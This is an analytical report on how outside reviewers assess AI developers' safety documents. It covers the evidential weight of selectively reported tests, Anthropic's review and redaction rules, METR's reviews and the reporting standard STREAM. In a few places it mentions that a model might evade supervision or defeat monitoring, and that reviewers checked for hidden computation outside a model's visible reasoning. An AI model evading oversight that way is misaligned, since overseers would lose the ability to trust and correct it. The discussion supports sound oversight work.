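Developers may reply that nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that they have offered the best evidence available. Auditors face a similar problem, because no audit can find every fraud. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) says that the limits of an audit do not justify accepting less than persuasive evidence. The best available evidence about a model may still be too weak to support the developer's claim, in which case the developer can narrow the claim or admit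 that it is releasing the model under uncertainty. But delaying a release deprives people of whatever benefits the model would have brought, and a standard that no developer could meet would block harmless models along with dangerous ones. The strength of evidence required should therefore depend on what could go wrong.

### More confidence for greater dangers

*Lessons from External Review* recommends that reviewers judge for themselves how much rigour a safety case needs, based on the severity of the harm, exposure to it, and how well people could control it. These factors come from the car industry, whose safety standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards by how badly they could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily a driver could avoid the accident. The grades run from A to D, the strictest, and a hazard gets a D only if it is in the worst class on all three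 factors.

Simple arithmetic shows why these factors matter. Let *q* be the probability that a safety claim is false. If it is false, let *N* be the number of dangerous situations expected each year, *u* the share that nobody brings under control, and *H* the harm from each of those. The expected harm per year is

*q* × *N* × *u* × *H*

To keep this product below a fixed limit, *q* must fall as any of the other three rises. Suppose the limit is $10,000 a year, one dangerous situation is expected each year, and people bring half of them under control. If an uncontrolled failure costs $1 million, the chance that the claim is false can be at most 2%. If it costs $1 billion, the chance can be at most 0.002%. The same evidence could therefore be enough for a model that drafts advertisements and far too little for one that runs a power grid. The formula also treats a thousand small losses as equal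 to one huge loss with the same total, so it probably understates how careful a developer should be about irreversible harm.

Exposure and control are hard to estimate for AI. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a single research team or by a company with 185,000 employees. Part of the danger may also be the model's ability to evade supervision, so a reviewer should not give full credit for monitoring that the model might defeat.

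*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) gives an example of a very demanding standard from civil aviation, where engineers must not expect a certain failure to happen even once in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type. A few hundred tests could not demonstrate a rate that low, even if the aircraft passed them all. Designers must therefore also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. A reviewer can similarly ask whether one failed safeguard would be enough to cause a disaster with an AI model.

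### What a reported test result is worth

A reviewer can measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio:

P(report given safe) / P(report given dangerous)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer would publish this report if the model were safe, divided by the probability that it would publish the same report if the model were dangerous. The reviewer multiplies the prior odds that the model is safe by this ratio, so a ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

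Suppose a safe model passes a certain test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. If the developer announces this one test in advance, runs it and reports a pass, that result is 4.5 times as likely (0.9 / 0.2) to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. A reviewer who began with even odds should now think the model 82% likely to be safe.

Now suppose the developer ran five independent tests and disclosed only that the model passed at least one. A safe model fails all five with probability 0.1^5, so it passes at least one about 99.999% of the time. A dangerous model fails all five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so it passes at least one about 67% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the same reviewer should be only 60% confident, even though the developer's statement is true.

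| What the developer reports | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the only test, announced in advance | 90% | 20% | 4.5 |
| Passed at least one of five tests | 99.999% | 67% | 1.5 |
| Passed exactly four of five | 33% | 0.64% | 51 |
| Passed exactly one of five | 0.045% | 41% | 0.001 |

A full report of four passes and one failure is much stronger evidence of safety than a report of a single pass, so developers who omit an isolated failure in order to look better may weaken their case with a careful reader. If a developer ran ten tests and disclosed only that the model passed at least one, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which makes the disclosure almost worthless as evidence. A reviewer should therefore ask how many tests the developer ran and whether it chose them all before seeing any results.

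These figures are invented, and real tests are rarely independent, because one flaw in the method can affect them all. Reviewers also seldom know the probabilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a similar exercise, in which two of its six authors asked whether each piece of Google DeepMind's evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. The exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. A reviewer can get most of the benefit by asking whether a developer with a dangerous model could have written the same sentence in its documentation.

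### Admissions and reassurances

By the same reasoning, a reviewer should give more credit to an admission against the developer's interest than to a reassurance. Suppose developers whose models have a serious flaw admit it 30% of the time and otherwise report finding none, while developers whose models don't have the flaw mistakenly report one 1% of the time. An admission is then 30 times as likely if the flaw exists as if it does not. A report of no flaw is only 1.4 times as likely if the model is sound (99% against 70%), because developers with flawed models often make the same report. American federal courts similarly can accept some second-hand statements that would normally be inadmissible, if the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

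A developer's admission deserves extra credit only for the fact it admits. When Anthropic listed its own lapses in 2024, it had little reason to invent them, so readers could reasonably believe they had happened. Its judgement that every lapse posed minimal risk was a reassurance, so it needed separate evidence.

Some admissions harm a developer less than they appear to. A developer may admit small faults so that readers will trust its larger claims, or disclose something that was about to become public anyway. A warning that a model is dangerously capable can also work as advertising, since investors and customers learn from it how powerful the product is. The reviewer should therefore ask how much the admission harmed the developer.

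### When silence is bad news

What a developer leaves out of its documentation can also be evidence. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why a buyer should expect the worst from a seller who withholds information about quality. Their argument applies when the seller can stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose five developers' models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test, where higher is safer. If none of them publishes, readers can only assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. Readers then know that the remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The average of the last two is 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Readers can then infer that the only silent developer scored low, almost as clearly as if it had published its 20.

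This argument makes the vague report on the five tests described earlier look much worse. The ratio is 1.5 if the developer would have said "at least one" however many tests the model had passed. But if readers are confident that a developer with two or more passes would have said so, then "at least one" means exactly one, and the ratio falls to 0.001.

The argument that silence implies bad news fails when a developer with good news also has a reason to stay silent. Details of a biology test might help someone build a weapon, and those of a training method might help a competitor. Suppose a developer would withhold a bad result 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. Silence is then nine times as likely after a bad result as after a good one, which makes it strong evidence of danger. If security concerns would lead the developer to withhold good results 90% of the time and bad ones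 every time, silence is only about 1.1 times as likely after a bad result, so it is almost no evidence of danger.

Silence justifies assuming the worst only if readers also know that the developer has a result to disclose. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they did not. Let *t* be the lowest score worth publishing. The silent group then includes developers with no result, whose models average 50, and developers with scores below *t*, whose models average *t*/2. A developer with a score of exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing, so *t* must equal the average of the whole silent group. This gives *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0, so *t* is about 41. Silence should therefore lower a reader's estimate from 50 to about 41, which is still well above the worst possible score of 0.

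The argument also depends on readers noticing what is missing and on penalties that deter lying. Few customers will notice that a test has disappeared from a two-hundred-page system card, so a reviewer can help by looking for such omissions and asking the developer whether it ran the test and, if so, why it left out the result.

A developer that withholds a result for security or to protect a trade secret may still be able to show it in confidence to a reviewer it trusts. Refusing to do so is more worrying than leaving the result out of the public text, because the stated reason no longer fully explains the refusal. Auditors reason this way too, and IFAC counts a manager's refusal to provide a requested statement as evidence in itself. But a refusal is weaker evidence if the reviewer cannot keep the information secure, or if the developer has never agreed to let anyone outside the company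 see it.

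## Who reviews, what they see and what they may publish

Developers and outside reviewers usually agree on what the reviewers will see and what they may publish before any confidential evidence is shared. Readers need to know these terms, because a favourable review is weak evidence if the developer could have suppressed an unfavourable one. Many evaluators don't report them. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports for *Audit Cards* (2025) and found that most left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest or the kind of access they had. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations that includes METR, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

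Section 3.6 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), sets out who reviews a risk report, what they see and what they must address. It does not cover system cards. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". For other reports it promises only to work toward a practice of comprehensive public review.

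A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

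In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count as such an acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, had already called the requirement for a "highly capable" model a very high bar.

A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version alone could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust or the officer responsible for the policy can decide whether a report meets this definition. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much.

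Outsiders may disagree with Anthropic about the evidence, but they have no say in whether a model counts as highly capable. Anthropic's duty to call in a reviewer therefore depends on an estimate that one reviewer, METR, has already disputed. After examining the August 2026 risk report and a private version of it, METR concluded that the public report understated how much AI research at Anthropic was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

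On 29 April 2026, Anthropic added another way to start a review by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request one. The Trust is an oversight body whose members hold no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. It can request a review of a whole risk report or of particular sections, whatever the model's abilities. But the review may be private, so the public might never learn its findings.

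The Trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic nevertheless arranged for METR to review two sections and for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. These reviews gave the public outside opinions that the policy did not guarantee, and Anthropic could decline to arrange such reviews for later reports.

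### Choosing a reviewer without a conflict of interest

Anthropic chooses the reviewers but must consult its board and get the Trust's approval. Reviewers need significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour, including how such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of whom to avoid is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

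The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the reporting chain must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic. This is stricter than a rule covering only the named reviewers, because a manager with shares could pressure a team that had none.

The rules still leave some conflicts of interest unresolved. "Entirely" is a weak test, since a firm that earned 80% of its revenue from AI developers would pass it. The policy does not specify whether a fee for the review counts as a financial interest. It also sets no waiting period for former employees, unlike California's new law on AI auditors. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. After such a sale, a reviewer could own a little of the company through a pension fund, and the policy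 has no exception for small holdings.

Even a reviewer with no conflict of interest may be more lenient than others, and the developer may know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving a certain flawed report. If the developer picked a reviewer at random, the report would get a favourable review 30% of the time. If it could predict what each of five candidates would conclude, it would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of finding at least one who would approve the report, and every reviewer would still be giving an honest opinion. The Trust can reject a candidate who seems too lenient, but it would need to know who else Anthropic had considered.

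Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the misalignment assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but it is not external.

### What the policy lets reviewers see

External reviewers receive a nearly complete report. Anthropic may remove only what it must to comply with legal prohibitions or preserve its legal rights, and it expects to do so rarely. It may not withhold passages merely because they are sensitive or might leak.

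The policy guarantees much less access to the evidence behind the report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions, but it does not promise access to test records, staff or the model. A reviewer who relied on these terms alone could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its stated facts but might be unable to check those facts.

What METR sees when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports varies widely. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, sample test data and answers to further questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, on Claude Opus 4.6, it supplied a similar internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in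 Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report and called their review relatively lightweight. A few weeks later, METR drew on extensive private data for another review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Under the policy, reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they dispute and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They must also assess the redactions.

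Since July 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to divide a report among reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This makes sense, because few organisations know both biology and AI research well. But a section may depend on a claim in another section that a different reviewer is checking. For example, an argument about misuse might assume that nobody can steal the model, and the biologist reviewing it may be unable to judge the company's computer security. Someone should be responsible for reading the whole report, but the policy does not assign this to anyone.

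### The timetable

Anthropic must send a risk report to its external reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. By then the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved the report and made their decisions about the models. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require this.

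The pilot review took 69 days, from 20 August to 28 October 2025. To check for misrepresentation, METR had asked to interview staff who had not seen their employer's written answers, but it had managed only one such interview by the end. Thirty days is probably enough to read an argument closely, but it leaves little time to check the facts with staff.

METR published its Opus 4.6 review in March, five weeks after the model's release and 29 days after the work officially began. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model.

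A late review may also describe models the company has since replaced. The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so the next report could come out soon after the reviews of the last one.

### Four tests of a redaction

Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report to meet legal obligations, protect intellectual property, protect public safety or preserve personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

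A member of the public cannot tell whether the hidden text fits the reason given. A reviewer who has read both versions can, and METR does this with four tests. Anthropic asked it to use them in the 2025 pilot, and the same four now appear in the policy:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the publicly stated reason.
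- **Balance:** whether the redaction strikes a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text matters to any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report.

A redaction can be justified because it protects a trade secret, yet still hide information needed to assess a model's safety. For example, a training method might be both a trade secret and the developer's main reason for believing that the model is safe.

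The public version of the Opus 4.6 report contained five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though Anthropic had also accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR thought the public safety label should also include operational security. It concluded that revealing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

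The redactions in the pilot report mattered more because they concealed information about how much the models differed from earlier ones. METR needed this information to judge the models' abilities and decide whether the report's conclusions also applied to Claude Opus 4.1, and it recommended that Anthropic summarise it. Anthropic then disclosed in the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR accepted that the estimate and the details themselves should stay private.

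This case reveals a weakness in the materiality test, which covers only the reviewer's disagreements. The redacted information was part of the reason METR agreed with Anthropic. Readers need to know about such a redaction just as much, because they cannot check the basis for the agreement. METR mentioned the redaction anyway, but a reviewer who followed the test's wording strictly could have left it out.

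The tests also miss anything the developer never wrote in the report. During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic gave METR information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether each piece belonged in the report. A developer could keep an awkward fact out of its report from the start, leaving no redaction to test. A reviewer can guard against this by listing the subjects, but not the details, of any important evidence from outside the report.

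### The developer's check before publication

Reviewers who see confidential material normally sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the developer reads the review before publication. Developers have good reason to want this check, because a reviewer may disclose something without realising it is secret.

Developers also have to trust the reviewer's computer security. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security.

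But a developer could use the same check to soften criticism or block a review. Anthropic's policy forbids reviewers to disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The terms of METR's reviews have often given Anthropic more control than the policy does.

| Review of Anthropic's work | What Anthropic could do before publication | What happened |
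|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Check the text under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Redact any part or veto the whole review | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
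| Automated research section, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

In the pilot, METR and Anthropic had only an informal understanding that the check was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. METR reported that the check did not change its conclusions or tone, but an informal understanding would have been hard to enforce in a dispute.

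A veto is more dangerous than a redaction, because the public may never learn that the review existed. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the work, that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if the review had not appeared. METR said at the time that it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. The October 2026 review was still subject to a veto, because METR had begun it under older terms.

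Reviewers can also publish more than one version. METR released both its first review of the Opus 4.6 report and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic changed its text. METR (2026) also promised a further update if Anthropic's public report differed in a way that materially affected METR's opinion. METR (2026) made the same promise for the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Without that promise, a developer could show a reviewer one version and publish another under the reviewer's approval.

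### When most of the evidence stays secret

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic tested these safeguards much harder. It was an independent risk assessment because METR wrote the argument itself, but its terms matched those of the review of the automated research section published the same day. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

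Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Secrecy would also benefit Anthropic commercially, and McCandlish acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

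METR says that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. This makes the secrecy more worrying for readers, because another expert might have interpreted the same data differently and the redactions prevent anyone from finding out.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, had raised a broader version of this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks outside evaluators could usefully verify commitments and audit compliance, but she also thinks the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods of measurement. Experts usually develop such methods by criticising one another's evidence, and they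 can't do that if only one outside organisation has seen it.

A trusted reviewer is still better than no outside reader. A developer could reduce the dependence on a single opinion by giving the same private evidence to a second, unconnected reviewer and publishing both conclusions. It would not have to reveal anything more to its competitors, provided the second reviewer kept secrets as well as the first.

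### No duty to reply

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to answer an external review. Any outside feedback available in time goes to the chief executive and the responsible officer before they approve a risk report, but they need not follow it or explain why they rejected it. Each new risk report must cover subjects such as changes in safety practices and missed goals, but it need not address the criticisms in earlier reviews.

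Anthropic has revised its reports after METR's criticism. But a company can choose which points to answer, and readers may not notice the ones it ignores. A stronger rule would require the company to reply publicly to each serious criticism by a deadline, by accepting it, rejecting it with reasons or explaining what further evidence the company needs.

### Terms at other developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes pilot agreements that gave the four participating companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. But it warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

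OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework left more to the company's discretion than Anthropic's rules do. OpenAI said it would work with outside testers if it decided a release warranted deeper testing and such testing was available and feasible. This promise covers only the testing of models and gives outsiders no right to review OpenAI's own safety argument. Google DeepMind has let outsiders review one of its safety cases, but it is not thereby committed to doing so again.

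Meta was one of the four participants in METR's pilot, and xAI did not take part. Both have signed the White House accord, which leaves the companies to set the standards for outside evaluation. Anthropic has a standing rule about who may review a safety document and what they may publish, but neither the pilot nor the accord is such a rule.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, including by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It announced the first team the following month. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and give the public their reasoned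 conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
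|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio has the weakest publication rights, although it is reviewing one of the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic has a good security reason to check what anyone publishes about biological weapons, but it could protect those details with a right to redact them instead of a right to block the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Until then, readers of a favourable SecureBio review should remember that Anthropic had to approve it.

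Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted text. The terms came out of a disagreement. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. McCandlish described METR's November assessment as separate from the embedded programme, so the assessment's heavy redactions don't show how the new terms work in practice.

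Critics also object that the companies choose their own evaluators, a concern experts raised about Anthropic and OpenAI in the Reuters report. Anthropic responds with criteria for independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic applies these criteria itself. Its policy requires the Trust to approve the choice of reviewer for a risk report but gives the Trust no role in deciding whether to drop a reviewer for being too critical.

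METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, which avoids the most obvious financial conflict. But AI companies have given it access to their models and free tokens (the units in which they measure use), as KSL reported, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. No donor can replace access to a company's unreleased models, so METR still has a reason to be lenient with the developer. Working in the company's offices could add to the pressure, since people find it harder to criticise colleagues they see every day.

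The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR has promised that its own report will describe the limits of its work. Private interviews would help evaluators most, because employees may know of problems that don't appear in the documents evaluators receive.

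Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from evaluators with employee-like access. The architecture can matter a great deal to a safety argument. Developers judge a model's intentions partly by reading its written reasoning, so in 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do an unusual amount of computing between the visible steps of its output. An evaluator who cannot inspect the architecture has to rely on the company's answer to such a question or look for indirect evidence.

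## Checking that the document is complete

An outside reviewer can do the first pass of a review without access to the company. The reviewer checks whether the document exists, whether the developer published it when promised, which version of the model it covers, and whether it contains everything the developer's safety framework requires. The evidence is mostly public, so readers can repeat the check.

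Sometimes a reviewer finds no document to check. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, checked whether 14 widely used image and video generators had public model or system cards. Several, including Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma, had none. Among the products with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The paper warns that a product without documentation may still have safeguards, so a reviewer should report only that the developer has published no evidence of them.

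A document can also exist but contain very little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 machine-readable inventories of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The inventories had a valid format but often lacked the model's intended use, its technical limitations and any assessment of safety risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar problem in cards for models that anyone can download and run. Their safety sections often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but omit how the developer tested the model and what failures the developer saw. A reviewer who checks only for a safety heading would miss these omissions.

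The reviewer should note which version of the model each test result describes. If that version is not the released version, the document should explain what changed and whether the released model is more capable.

A reviewer can check a document against the framework in force at the time by listing every duty, with its trigger and deadline, and noting where the developer fulfilled each one. The result can depend on the meaning of a single undefined word.

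### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The same day, the company published an update on the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed the analysis in its latest risk report if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the report. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It had started using Mythos internally on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Its launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and many of the partners had also been using the model for several weeks.

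*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably broke the first rule. The framework did not define public deployment. In its system card, Anthropic quoted that rule when explaining its decisions about Mythos, even though the general public could not use the model. The author infers that Anthropic counted the April release, which gave access to more than 40 further organisations, as a public deployment, and sees no principled reason not to count the earlier release to the launch partners too. If that earlier release counts, the discussion was weeks late.

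A commenter who does not work at Anthropic disagreed, arguing that a deployment is public only when a member of the general public can use the model, so this rule required nothing of Anthropic. The passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from when Anthropic still planned a general release. One reply accepted this definition of "public" as reasonable but pointed out that the framework would then have no rule for a release to a few outside companies. Another commenter objected that Anthropic should not benefit from ambiguity in its own commitments.

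The commenter's reading is closer to ordinary English, while the author's is closer to Anthropic's own system card. A reviewer cannot settle this from the text, so they should ask the company which release it counted and when each group got access.

The 30-day rule is even harder to apply. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant extra risk, and version 3.0 set no date for that decision. If Anthropic had decided on the first day of internal use, the discussion would have been due around 25 March. If it decided after 8 March, or never did, it complied with the rule. The risk update described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" without stating whether the increase was significant. The post's author considers it unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule. Anthropic reworded the rule on 2 April, but the old text applies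 to the earlier weeks.

IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* uses the same model to argue that internal use can create risks that rules for outside release don't address. The LessWrong author thinks the missed deadline matters little for catastrophic risk, but treats it as evidence of how reliably Anthropic follows its checklist. That seems fair, although one disputed case is weak evidence.

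A reviewer can also miss a topic because the document covers it under a different heading. Anthropic's framework lists "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" among its four categories of dangerous ability. The summary in the Mythos system card instead has an entry for "risks from misaligned models", and a footnote in a later section links the two terms. A reviewer who searched the summary for the framework's wording would wrongly record an omission.

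### What STREAM asks for

A document can meet every requirement in a safety framework and still describe its tests too briefly for anyone to judge them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for what a developer should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but not red-teaming or trials that measure how much a model helps people.

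| Group | Criteria | What the report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; which results would establish or rule out the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; how the grading rules came about; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to get the best performance |
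| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts scored and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; likely near-term progress; how long staff had to consider the results; any disagreements |

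A report earns 1 point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard lists the minimum a report must include and the further details needed for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. A report that gave the number of runs but no such measure would score zero, because extra details do not make up for a missing minimum.

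McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it meets all the criteria. They still award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. A developer can leave out details that might help someone build a weapon, but should show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement.

At most 23 criteria usually apply to a single test, because some criteria are alternatives to each other. A test normally has either human or automated graders, and it either has a human baseline or doesn't.

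### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three settled any differences. They also sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

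Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by some report on some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the remaining seven of the 23 even partly. Each report did much worse on its own. Counting partly met criteria, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

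None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security worries or commercial secrecy may explain some of these gaps. But many other gaps were easy to fix, because the missing detail was already in the benchmark's original paper.

Two of the omissions hid facts that bear directly on risk. The Gemini report compared the model's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

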